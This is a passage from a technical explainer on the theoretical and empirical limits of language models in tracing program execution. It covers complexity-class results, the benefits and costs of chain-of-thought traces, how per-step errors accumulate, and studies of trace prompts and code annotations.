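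Swaps can still be combined in pairs. Lines 2 and 3 together give `a` the old value of `c`, `c` the old value of `e`, and `e` the old value of `a`, so one rearrangement can replace both lines. Combining pairs, then pairs of pairs, reduces 1,000 swaps to a single rearrangement in ten rounds, but each doubling of the program's length adds another round.

Many loops don't allow even this shortcut. In the four-pass example with the condition `s <= 0`, the effect of each pass depends on the current total. If that loop ran for 1,000 passes, a summary of the last 500 would have to list a result for every value `s` might have at the start of those passes, whereas the summary for swaps needs only five entries. Sinha and colleagues also tested long products of 2 × 2 matrices (grids of four numbers), because theorists generally believe that these can't be computed in a fixed number of parallel steps.

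An update can read the current state and still be easy to combine. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of a light switch. The statement `on = not on` reads the old value of `on`, but the combined effect of repeating it depends only on whether the number of repeats is odd or even.

### TC0 and NC1

Complexity theorists study these limits with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates from an input to the output, so it measures how many steps have to happen one after another. Two classes of problems matter here:

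| Class | Circuit depth | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | The same for every input length | Any number of inputs per gate, including majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 |
| NC1 | Can grow with the logarithm of the input length | A limited number of inputs per gate, and no majority gates |

In both classes, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length n, for example like n² or n³ but not like 2ⁿ. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Theorists widely believe that NC1 contains more problems, but no one had proved it by August 2026. That month, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) listed as open even the weaker statement that TC0 differs from the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

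*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 when it answers without writing out intermediate steps. The proof allows arithmetic precision to grow slowly with prompt length, so the limit also applies to real models, whose precision is fixed.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal connected this limit to state tracking. A theorem from the 1980s shows that tracking five objects through arbitrary swaps is as hard as any problem in NC1. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can correctly track five swapped variables in programs of every length without writing out intermediate steps. The same applies to evaluating code in general, since code can contain such swaps.

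The researchers also trained small networks on three kinds of update, each with 60 possible values. One was addition on a 60-minute clock, where order doesn't matter. Order matters in the other two, but only one of them is as hard as any problem in NC1. Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences in both order-dependent tasks, even though TC0 circuits can solve the easier one. Either transformers can't express the TC0 solution to that task or they have trouble learning it. A simple recurrent network, an older design that carries its state from each token to the next, learned all three tasks with one layer.

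### What the theorems leave open

These theorems concern programs of unlimited length, so they can't show that a particular model will fail on a particular short program. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how many layers are enough when the length is limited. For tasks such as tracking n swaps, they describe a transformer with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Ten swaps need at most 21 layers. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps and 80 layers for about 262,000. Merrill and Sabharwal give higher figures, 107 and 440,000, but those leave out the rounding.

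The formula shows that a suitable network exists, but training may not find it. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on rearrangements of five objects. According to the line they fitted to the best runs, 6 layers could follow about 23 updates and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the number of updates took roughly five more layers, close to the four in the formula. Making a six-layer network twice as wide added only about seven updates.

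Those networks learned a single task from 100 million examples, whereas a language model has to follow whatever program it receives and may fall far short of what its layers allow. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to add the numbers for certain words. Without a chain of thought, even the largest open models they tested in 2025 couldn't reliably handle more than six words. Sums are in TC0, so the theorems don't explain this failure. The cause is more likely what the models learned from training.

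### How written steps help

When a model writes down a program state that has reached the top layer, that state becomes available at the bottom layer again, so the network can use all its layers for the next update. If the model writes the five values after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time.

The number of steps matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) analyses how the power of a transformer grows with the number of tokens it may write first. Together with later results from Merrill and Sabharwal and the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, it gives this picture for an input of length n:

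| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer with fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| About log n | Nothing outside TC0 |
| About n | More problems, including tracking swaps |
| Any fixed power of n | Every problem solvable in polynomial time |

A chain of thought that only briefly summarizes a long run isn't always enough to track the program's state. For the hardest kinds of state tracking, the chain of thought has to grow much faster than the logarithm of the program's length, and writing down the state after each update is enough.

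Training can find such a method, at least in a simple case. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved that a one-layer transformer can learn to track rearrangements by writing out each state. With clock-like updates, a network trained on short problems could solve much longer ones, but with general rearrangements it could solve problems only a constant factor longer. This is because many different rearrangements send a given object to the same place, which makes it harder for attention to pick out the relevant one.

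### What written steps cost

The length of a full trace depends on how much of the program's work is executed rather than on the length of its code. In *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation*, Sun (2025) estimates that the number of tokens is proportional to k × N × T, where k is the number of passes through a loop, N the number of lines and T the length of the list the program works on. The list length matters because a trace may have to include the whole list after each change.

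Sun's traces record only a line number and any changed value, yet they average roughly ten tokens per step. At that rate, tracing a loop with three lines and 1,000 passes would take about 30,000 tokens. Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a trace roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention.

Another solution is to build networks that can carry a state forward without writing it down. Olmo Hybrid replaces three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent layers. In small tests of tracking variables through swaps, transformers quickly became less accurate as the number of swaps grew, while recurrent and mixed networks stayed nearly perfect. Purely recurrent networks had trouble looking up an item in a long list, because their state has a fixed size. Only the mixed networks could reliably do both, as when finding `bits[a]` after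 `a` has been swapped many times.

The advantage on these tests didn't carry over to coding benchmarks in general. After the second stage of training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid averaged 32.9% on a group of coding benchmarks, while a similar transformer averaged 32.1%.

### How small errors add up

A model that writes every step still has to get every step right. Suppose it makes a mistake in each step with probability e, regardless of what happened before, and never corrects one. The probability that all T steps are right is then

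(1 − e)^T.

With one mistake per 1,000 steps on average, e is 0.001, and a run of 1,000 steps has about a 37% chance of being free of mistakes:

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | About 69 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | About 693 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | About 6,930 |

The last column uses a formula from Sinha and colleagues, ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e), where e is the error rate per step. It gives the number of steps a model can complete without error half the time. Making errors ten times rarer makes that number about ten times larger. On ten-step programs, though, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the score by only nine points, so models that differ greatly on long programs can score similarly on a short test.

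Real models don't meet the formula's assumptions exactly. Some steps are harder than others, a model may correct an earlier mistake, and a wrong value may not affect the final answer. The experiments below show how far off the formula can be.

### Traces longer than those in training

Sun tested step-by-step execution directly, counting a trace as correct only if every step was right. Sun trained small transformers, with about 154 million parameters, on simple Python programs that had no nested loops and no arithmetic beyond adding or subtracting 1. The training traces had at most 103 steps.

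The networks differed in how they represented the position of each token. Rotary encoding, or RoPE, is the standard method. NoPE adds no position information. NaPE makes half of the attention units favour recent tokens and leaves the other half without position information. The last column is what the formula predicts for the longest traces if the error rate stays the same as on traces of 90 to 103 steps, using the middle of each range as the length:

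| Position method | 90–103 steps | 121–142 steps | 172–300 steps | Prediction for 172–300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 92.6% | 78.5% | 3.9% | 83% |
| NoPE | 99.0% | 91.6% | 14.2% | 98% |
| NaPE | 98.3% | 97.9% | 93.5% | 96% |

The prediction is close for NaPE and badly wrong for the other two. For NoPE, the error rate per step must have risen from about 0.01% to at least 0.6%. The individual steps were no harder, so the error rate probably rose because the traces were longer than any in the training data. Accumulating errors account for only a small part of NoPE's drop in accuracy.

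Every method Sun tried had trouble with longer programs. When the longest training program had 40 lines, no network got more than 65% of the traces right on programs of 41 to 60 lines. These networks are tiny compared with commercial models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the results show that a network can be almost perfect at the lengths it was trained on and still fail at two or three times that length.

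### When the average misleads

Panda and colleagues' results on arithmetic lists seem to deviate from the formula in the opposite direction. Their average accuracy of 63% on 5-step lists would mean an error rate of about 9% per step. At that rate, almost no 95-step list should come out right, yet average accuracy on those lists was still 20%.

This is probably because the average combines 15 very different models and several kinds of arithmetic. Suppose one model makes mistakes in 0.1% of steps and another in 20%. Their average accuracy is 66% on 5 steps and still 45% on 95, because the first model's accuracy hardly falls. It is therefore a mistake to calculate a single error rate from an average over many models.

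The error rate also depends on what a step requires. Accuracy fell by almost 24 percentage points when steps could use any of the last seven values instead of only the most recent ones. Accuracy on lists with only addition or only subtraction was about 35 points higher than on lists with only multiplication or only division, though huge numbers probably explain part of that gap. When a response contained more than one answer, the later ones almost never corrected a wrong first answer.

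### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula also assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models keep a running total. On each turn, the model looked up the number for a given word and added it to the total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

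Accuracy on individual turns fell too. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early error couldn't lower later scores just by being carried forward.

To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history was correct, so the length of the conversation wasn't the problem for them, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. One plausible explanation is that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

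Qwen3 models with reasoning on didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But their reasoning on each turn didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. A model that traces a program within one chain of thought has to build each state on the one before, so this result doesn't show that a reasoning model can recover from a wrong value in its own trace.

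Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single response while getting at least 80% of the totals right. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If every addition were a separate step with the same error rate, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 9,750 steps. All three models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A sum is easier to check than a computation in which every update depends on the current state, because a model can split the sum into blocks and check each one separately.

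## Does asking for a line-by-line trace help?

Asking for a line-by-line trace helps some models that would otherwise answer too soon, and it gives the reader intermediate values to check. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. Reasoning models write out many steps without being told to, and there is little evidence that a stricter format makes them more accurate.

### Scratchpads in 2021

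In 2021, language models could write short programs but were poor at predicting what those programs return. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* tested a model with 137 billion parameters on MBPP, a collection of about 1,000 short Python problems with three test cases each. Given a function and an input, the model predicted the right output 16.4% of the time. It scored 27.2% when the prompt left out the code and gave two other inputs with their outputs. Adding the code to those examples raised the score only to 28.8%, so the model seems to have made little use of the code.

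Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, had a model of the same size write a "scratchpad", a text of intermediate steps, before its answer. For code, the scratchpad was a trace listing each executed line and the values of the local variables. This is one of their programs, shortened and with new variable names:

```
def f(x):
    n = 2
    while n > 0:
        n -= 1
        x *= 2
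    return x
```

For an input of 6, `x` goes from 6 to 12 to 24 while `n` counts down to 0. The trace has 11 steps, including the function's definition and the call, and each further pass through the loop would add three.

| Test | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Small generated programs, three examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Small generated programs, after training | 20% | 41.5% |
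| MBPP, after training on 374 problems | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| MBPP, after training on 17,000 generated programs as well | 5.1% | 17.3% |

Only the 26.5% score measures what a prompt can do without further training, and it depends on a change to the grading. Each trace was supposed to end with the value of a variable called `output`, but the model kept using the name of the variable that the function returns, so the researchers checked that variable instead. The score would have been about zero under the original rule.

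In the MBPP figures, a problem counts as solved only if the model gets all three test cases right. When test cases are counted separately, the model did slightly better with a scratchpad (24.6%) than without one (22.0%), even with little training data. But only 6.7% of its traces were correct throughout, so nearly three quarters of its right answers followed a flawed trace. When the training data included traces from several more sources, the model got 46.0% of outputs and 41.9% of whole traces right.

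In a separate test on addition, Nye and colleagues trained models to use a scratchpad and then retrained them to answer directly. The scratchpad training did not significantly improve the direct answers. This suggests that scratchpads help because the model writes out the steps when it answers, as the theory of transformers would predict, and not just because the training examples contain extra information.

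### When models skip the trace

In *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024) tested six models on several kinds of Python program, usually with three runs of 30 programs each. The models included LLaMA3-70B, an open model from 2024, and a 2023 version of GPT-4. In the standard prompt, the researchers told the models to think step by step but didn't specify the steps.

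The simplest programs had no branches or loops, only lines such as `a1 += a2`, `a0 -= a2` and `a1 = a0`. GPT-4 and LLaMA3-70B were the most reliable on programs of 10 to 50 such lines, while the three weakest models failed even on short ones. Most errors, including more than 95% of GPT-4's, came in responses that gave only a final result. The missing trace is therefore a likely cause, but the researchers don't report how many correct answers also lacked one.

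Every model had trouble with the logical operators `&=` and `|=`. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few examples of them. The operators are also harder to compute than they look, because they combine whole numbers digit by digit in binary. For example, `-5 & -3` is -7, which is hard to see without writing both numbers in binary. A trace that gives only the value after each line leaves out these binary steps.

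In other programs, only some lines affected the requested variable. In this example, shortened and with new names, the question is the final value of `x`:

```
p = q = 1
x = y = z = -1
p -= q
x -= y
z &= x
x |= z
p += q
q -= x
```

After the two setup lines, only the three middle lines affect `x`, and they leave it at 0. These lines belong to the program slice for `x`, so a full trace takes about twice the necessary work. GPT-4 and LLaMA3-70B both did better when the relevant part was short, though GPT-4's accuracy dropped sharply as the relevant part approached the length of the whole program.

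Following only the relevant variables has its own danger. In one response, GPT-4 was looking for the final value of `a4` in a program that contains these lines, with `a1` at 1 and `a3` at 10 beforehand:

```
a3 += a3
a4 = a3
a1 -= a3
a3 += a1
a3 += a1
```

The right answer is 20, the value of `a3` when `a4 = a3` runs. GPT-4 applied all the updates to `a3` in the five lines, including the two that come after `a4 = a3`, and answered 22. It also used 1 for `a1` in those updates, although `a1 -= a3` had already changed it to -19. Writing the state after each line, in order, would have recorded `a4` as 20 before the later updates to `a3`.

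Accuracy on nested loops fell most once there were more than two levels. GPT-4 did much better than LLaMA3-70B on these programs while writing fewer tokens, and the researchers conclude that it guessed the results from patterns. But it may have correctly calculated some of them without tracing every pass. One sample function starts at -2 and adds 2 on each of 10 passes, so the answer can be calculated directly as -2 + 10 × 2 = 18.

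Sorting gave the clearest case of a model not following the program. On the longest lists, with 40 numbers, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote less than on shorter ones and simply gave the sorted list, often correctly. La Malfa and colleagues call this "lazy execution". This shortcut works only if the code sorts the list, and a model can still make a mistake when writing out the result. One response to a list of 30 numbers left out one of the four copies of 58.

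### The Chain of Simulation prompt

To make models follow the code, La Malfa and colleagues wrote a prompt called Chain of Simulation. It shows the program and then gives three instructions: simulate it instruction by instruction, report the trace at the end of each iteration, and think step by step before giving the output for a stated input. Compared with an ordinary chain of thought, it had these effects:

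| Programs | GPT-4 | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line code | Better | Level or slightly worse |
| Code where only some lines matter | Better | Level or slightly worse |
| Nested loops | Worse | Better |

The paper's text lists nested loops among both GPT-4's gains and its losses. According to its chart captions, GPT-4's accuracy on them fell.

A likely reason is that the prompt led GPT-4 to abandon a shortcut that worked. Nine nested loops with two passes each run the innermost statement 512 times, so a full trace gives the model hundreds of chances to make a mistake. LLaMA3-70B was already trying to work through the passes one by one, so the prompt was less likely to hurt its results.

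The researchers also altered five well-known algorithms. One altered version adds even numbers and subtracts odd ones, where the original adds them all. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and LLaMA3-70B were accurate on the originals but much less so on the altered versions, and Chain of Simulation recovered only a little of the loss. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same test on the same three models, so it adds no independent evidence for the prompt.

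In one altered algorithm, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 got every answer wrong. It was meant to be a version of bubble sort that puts the largest numbers first, with these two lines in the inner loop:

```
c[j]   = max(c[j], c[j+1])
c[j+1] = min(c[j], c[j+1])
```

This code doesn't swap the two items, although La Malfa and colleagues describe it as a more convoluted way to do so. If `c` is [1, 3], the first line overwrites the 1, giving [3, 3], and the second line then compares 3 with 3. A model that treats the code as a sort will answer [3, 1], but the program returns [3, 3]. This may well explain the zero score, and a model that wrote out the list after each line would have had a good chance of avoiding the mistake.

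Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help LLaMA3-70B, and it hurt on long programs, where the examples took up space the model needed for its own trace. One example was also faulty. Its program adds to a variable, `a4`, that it never sets, but the trace starts `a4` at 4. The result is therefore weak evidence against worked examples in general.

### What a trace shows in the four-pass example

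Applied to the four-pass example, Chain of Simulation asks for the state at the end of each pass. This separates two mistakes that both lead to the same wrong answer, 2:

| After pass | Correct (i, s) | `i++` misread as `++i` | Wrong branch in pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (2, -2) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (3, 6) | (3, 6) |
| 4 | (4, -2) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |

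The two wrong traces agree from the third pass on, so only the first two states show which mistake was made. If the trace also lists each executed statement, the wrong branch is easy to see because `s += i++ * 2` runs while `i` is odd. A skipped pass is also easy to see because `i` jumps by 2, and so is a final answer that differs from the last state.

The misread increment is harder to catch because every state in that column follows from the one before if `i++` is read as `++i`. A model that checks its own trace with the same misreading will find nothing wrong. To spot the error, the reader has to know that `i++ * 2` is 0 when `i` starts at 0. Moving the increment into its own statement would remove the problem, but asking for a longer trace might only repeat the misreading.

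### Newer models and intermediate values

Gao and colleagues compared several prompts on eight newer models, though none of the prompts was Chain of Simulation. The closest was an ordinary chain of thought. They also tested RHDA, a method in which a model revises its answer after feedback. "Outputs" below is the percentage of problems for which a model got every output of every version right, and "steps" is the percentage of questions about intermediate values that it got right:

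| Model | Outputs, direct | Outputs, chain of thought | Outputs, two rounds of RHDA | Steps, direct | Steps, chain of thought | Steps, two rounds of RHDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85 | 88 | 87 | 19 | 65 | 69 |
| o3 | 84 | 82 | 86 | 10 | 68 | 68 |
| Claude 4.5 | 66 | 68 | 81 | 62 | 64 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 | 65 | 71 | 68 | 65 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 42 | 52 | 71 | 28 | 65 | 65 |
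| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 34 | 73 | 63 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude 3.7 | 12 | 56 | 65 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Qwen-3 | 5 | 12 | 47 | 9 | 19 | 22 |

A chain of thought greatly changed Claude 3.7's output score but changed GPT-5's by only two or three problems. On intermediate values, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 improved greatly, while both Claude models and both DeepSeek models barely changed.

The prompts and the questions probably explain some of this. o3 reasons before it answers regardless of the prompt, so its rise from 10% to 68% can't come simply from being allowed to reason. The wording may have changed the form of its answers or how long it reasoned. With a chain of thought, seven of the models scored between 63% and 68% on intermediate values, which is strange because their output scores ranged from 34% to 88%. Language models wrote the intermediate-value questions and human experts checked them, but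 some may still be ambiguous or have incorrect reference answers.

The kind of question made little difference to accuracy. Averaged over the models, direct answers were right 44% to 47% of the time on arithmetic, conditions, variable histories and loop boundaries. A chain of thought raised all four to between 66% and 69%. Even with the best prompt, no model got every intermediate question right on more than 32% of the problems.

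With Chain of Code, in which a model reasons by writing code and emulating its execution, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 predicted outputs better than with an ordinary chain of thought, but the other six models did worse.

RHDA raised most output scores well above those for a chain of thought, but hardly changed the scores on intermediate values. A second round sometimes did harm, because when RHDA misclassified a correct output as incorrect, the models often changed intermediate reasoning that had been right. Asking a model to "check the trace again" may cause the same problem.

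### A small model on Kotlin code

*Code Comprehension in LLMs* (Hiremath, 2026), a master's thesis at Saarland University, found no prompt that helped consistently. It tested DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a small open model, on 88 new Kotlin programs with four prompts: a plain instruction, a chain of thought, a worked example, and a worked example with a chain of thought.

The choice of prompt had no statistically significant effect on output prediction or program slices, and made no reliable difference to def-use chains, which link each place where a variable gets a value to the later places that read it. When the prompt included a worked example, the model was better at dividing code into basic blocks, the straight runs of statements that make up a control-flow graph. The example may have helped by showing what the answer should look like.

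These are the percentages of programs for which at least one of five responses contained something correct:

| Task | Plain instruction | Chain of thought | Worked example | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program output | 70.5 | 68.2 | 73.9 | 72.7 |
| Program slice | 95.5 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 95.5 |
| Def-use chains | 23.9 | 25.0 | 28.4 | 34.1 |

A response passes if it has a single correct element, which is a very low standard. For the main comparisons, Hiremath kept whichever of the five responses best matched the correct answer. This can hide a prompt's effect on a typical response, because every prompt gets five chances.

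The prompt's wording may also have weakened the chain of thought. The instruction was to "perform chain-of-thought prompting", which is an odd way to ask for intermediate steps. The plain prompt for program output included an instruction to give the output without describing it. If the chain-of-thought version kept that line, it both asked for reasoning and discouraged it. The thesis is good evidence that adding a phrase to the prompt doesn't fix a small model's errors, but it is little evidence of how a well-specified trace would work on a stronger model.

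### Length and reliability

A trace that records the program's state after every statement gets long quickly. The four-pass example needs 15 entries if the trace includes the two initial assignments and every condition check, but only four if it records one state per pass. Nye and colleagues' model could write at most 512 tokens, and the traces fit within that limit for only 212 of MBPP's 500 test problems.

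Current models can write far more, so the length of a trace is rarely a problem for a short function. CWM's traces were shorter on average than its natural-language reasoning. But according to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), scratchpads can become hard to use reliably over long sequences, and they store each state with no check that it follows from the one before.

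In a 2025 study by La Malfa and colleagues, GPT-4o often stopped its step-by-step reasoning midway, skipped updates or made sign errors on programs where only some lines mattered. It also sometimes kept using a variable's old value after the program had set it to zero. Even with a prompt for a line-by-line trace, someone still has to check that no lines are missing.

A response can also look like a trace without showing each iteration. La Malfa and colleagues present one answer as an example of correct, explicit simulation, but the model only lists the function's five loops and gives each variable's value after its loop has finished. It also gets the last value wrong. It describes starting at 1 and multiplying by -2 ten times, and reports -1,024. The correct result is 1,024, because multiplying an even number of negative numbers gives a positive result.

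*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* distinguishes the first wrong statement in a trace from failures of the trace as a whole. These wider failures include steps that contradict each other, an early miscalculation that the model keeps reusing, and steps that aren't in the code. A reader can find contradictions by comparing the steps with each other, and invented steps by comparing the trace with the code. Finding a miscalculation requires recomputing values, which is usually quicker to do by running the code.

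## Does annotating or rewriting the code help?

Annotations have helped older models judge whether a program does what it should, but the gains on a full benchmark were small. There is little evidence that annotations help current models predict exact outputs. The evidence that false comments lower accuracy is much stronger. No published experiment appears to have tested whether splitting dense statements into simple ones improves output prediction.

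### How HoarePrompt annotates a program

In *HoarePrompt* (Bouras, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a language model annotates a program and then uses the annotations to judge whether the program meets a task description. The name refers to Hoare logic, a system from 1969 for proving programs correct. It pairs each piece of code with a precondition, which is true before the code runs, and a postcondition, which is true afterwards. These conditions are normally written as formulas, but HoarePrompt uses plain language. For example, if `x` is a full name before `x = x.split()[0]` runs, it is a first name afterwards.

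Their main example is a function that should return the largest product of any sublist, meaning a run of neighbouring items. This is a simplified version with the same bug:

```
def max_product(xs):
    if not xs:
        return float('-inf')
    best = high = low = xs[0]
    for x in xs[1:]:
        options = (x, x * high, x * low)
        high, low = max(options), min(options)
    best = max(best, high)
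    return best
```

The line that updates `best` should be inside the loop. For the list [2, 3, -1], the function returns 2 instead of 6, because the third item replaces the product 2 × 3 before the code saves it. HoarePrompt works through such a program in five steps:

| Step | Result here |
|---|---|
| Derive a precondition from the task | `xs` is a list of integers |
| Describe the state after each block, such as the `if` | `xs` is a list of integers and isn't empty |
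| Summarise the loop from its first three passes | `high` is the largest product of a sublist that ends at the last item |
| Insert the descriptions as comments | Comments after the `if`, the loop and the `return` |
| Judge the annotated program | Incorrect, because it ignores most sublists that end earlier |

The model handles one block at a time, and each postcondition becomes the next block's precondition. At a branch, it works out a postcondition for each side and merges the two. In the four-pass example, suppose `s` is even before a pass. The even branch adds twice a whole number to `s`. In the odd branch, `++i` makes an odd number even, and the code subtracts the result from `s`. Both branches keep `s` even, so the merged postcondition is that `s` is even. This covers every possible run, not just the one that a trace follows.

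For a loop, the model works out the state after each of the first three passes, then uses those three results as examples to write a postcondition for the whole loop. One loop in the paper finds the smallest difference between a list's first item and any other item. When Qwen2.5-72B summarised it directly, it described the smallest difference between neighbouring items. Working through one pass didn't correct this, probably because the first two items are also neighbours. For the list [4, 9, 8], both descriptions give 5 after one comparison, but after two the correct description gives 4 and the model's gives 1.

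The first three passes can also be misleading. Suppose the four-pass example stops at an input `n` instead of 4. After the first three passes, `s` is 0, -2 and 2, which suggests it will keep alternating between -2 and 2. The fourth pass fits this pattern, but `s` is 6 after the fifth.

### From one bug to 645 programs

Bouras and colleagues gave four models the buggy product function with and without annotations, using six different prompts and collecting ten answers to each. These are the shares of answers that identified the bug, at the lowest of three randomness settings:

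| Model | Without annotations | With annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 15% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 12% |

This shows that an accurate annotation can make a bug much easier to see, but the test used only one program. It didn't include the correct version, so a model that called every program buggy would have scored 100%.

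The full benchmark is a better test. It has 645 Python solutions to contest problems from early 2024, of which 322 are wrong. Many of the wrong ones are a programmer's last failed attempt before a correct one, so their bugs tend to be subtle. The researchers scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect judgements and 0 for random guessing. When half the programs are correct, it equals

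MCC = (a − b) / √((a + b)(2 − a − b)),

where a is the share of correct programs that the model accepts and b is the share of buggy programs that it accepts.

| Model | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | HoarePrompt without loop passes | Full HoarePrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.055 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.137 | 0.123 | 0.158 | 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.169 | 0.193 | 0.231 | 0.259 |
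| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.161 | 0.157 | 0.209 | 0.250 |

HoarePrompt's average score is 61% higher than chain-of-thought prompting's, but both are low. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of buggy programs rejected, so guessing would give 50%. It rose only from 56.8% to 60.6%.

Compared with the plain prompt, HoarePrompt also made every model miss more bugs:

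| Model | Correct programs accepted, plain → HoarePrompt | Buggy programs accepted, plain → HoarePrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% → 70% | 15% → 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% → 59% | 13% → 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% → 67% | 23% → 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% → 90% | 51% → 69% |

With the plain prompt, the Qwen models rejected most programs, including most of the correct ones. HoarePrompt scored higher because the models accepted many more correct programs, although the single-bug demonstration suggests the opposite. Compared with chain-of-thought prompting, HoarePrompt led Qwen2.5-72B to accept fewer buggy programs (41% instead of 53%) but Qwen2.5-7B to accept more (55% instead of 48%).

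When the researchers read the model's incorrect judgements, they found annotations that left out edge cases or stated the wrong general rule for a loop. Sometimes an annotation revealed a problem, but the model ignored it because the code looked like a normal solution.

They also had the models write test cases, then ran the programs on them. This rejected about 93% of the correct programs, because a single wrong expected output makes a program fail. In 58% of these mistakes, the model had described the logic correctly but miscalculated the result.

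### What the loop passes add, and what they cost

Working through the first passes of each loop raised the average score by about a quarter. In a pilot with Llama on 140 other programs, the score was 0.211 with no passes worked through, 0.228 with one, 0.262 with three and 0.231 with five. With so few programs, the difference between three and five could be due to chance.

More annotations weren't better either. In pilots, comments at the main points of a program raised the score by 62% over a chain of thought, while describing the state everywhere raised it by 20%. Bouras and colleagues suggest that too much detail dilutes the model's focus.

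HoarePrompt used 64 times as many tokens as a chain of thought, or about 6 times as many without the loop passes. The researchers didn't let the chain of thought use a similar number of tokens, for example by taking a majority vote over many answers, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. All four models are from 2024 and have no reasoning mode, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

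### Giving a 2026 model an invariant

Judging correctness also differs from predicting an output, which requires exact values. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* includes a small trial of output prediction on 12 difficult programs with long runs, half in Python and half in C++. GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning set to high, predicted each program's output in six separate sessions, three without help and three with an invariant in the prompt.

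The invariants were facts such as how each value follows from earlier ones or how to break the problem into parts, and none of them revealed the answer. The researchers checked them on small examples, by separate calculation or by running code, but didn't formally prove them.

| Answer format | Correct without invariant | Correct with invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 24 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
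| Explanation, then output | 24 of 36 | 24 of 36 |

A difference of two answers is too small to show that the invariants helped. One program went from no correct answers to one in both formats, and most programs' results didn't change. The effect on reasoning length was also unclear, since total reasoning tokens fell by 17% in one format and rose by 2% in the other.

The explanations suggest why the invariants helped so little. In some, the model restated the rule correctly but then made a mistake in the arithmetic, the state tracking, reading the input or copying the result. An invariant can save a model from discovering a rule itself, but the model still has to apply it correctly. A strong reasoning model may also find many such rules on its own. With only 12 programs, though, the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit.

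### Assertions that a computer can check

A plain-language annotation may be vague or wrong, and no program can check it. An assertion is an annotation in code that stops the program if a condition is false. In the four-pass example, `assert s % 2 == 0` at the end of the loop body checks the invariant that `s` is even, so it catches any mistake that makes `s` odd but misses a wrong value that is even.

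*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) trained models to write assertions at intermediate points in a program. The method, SpecCoder, builds its training data from correct programs and versions of them with one-line bugs. It keeps only bugs that make a program fail some but not all of its tests. A teacher model inserts assertions and revises them based on how they perform when the programs run. An annotated program enters the training data only if every assertion always holds on the correct version and catches at least 90% of the bugs that could affect it.

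The researchers then tested the trained models on 150 contest problems that were not in the training data:

| Model | Assertions hold on correct code, before → after training | Buggy versions caught, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28% → 44% | 17% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 52% → 65% | 20% → 77% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 63% → 81% | 26% → 68% |

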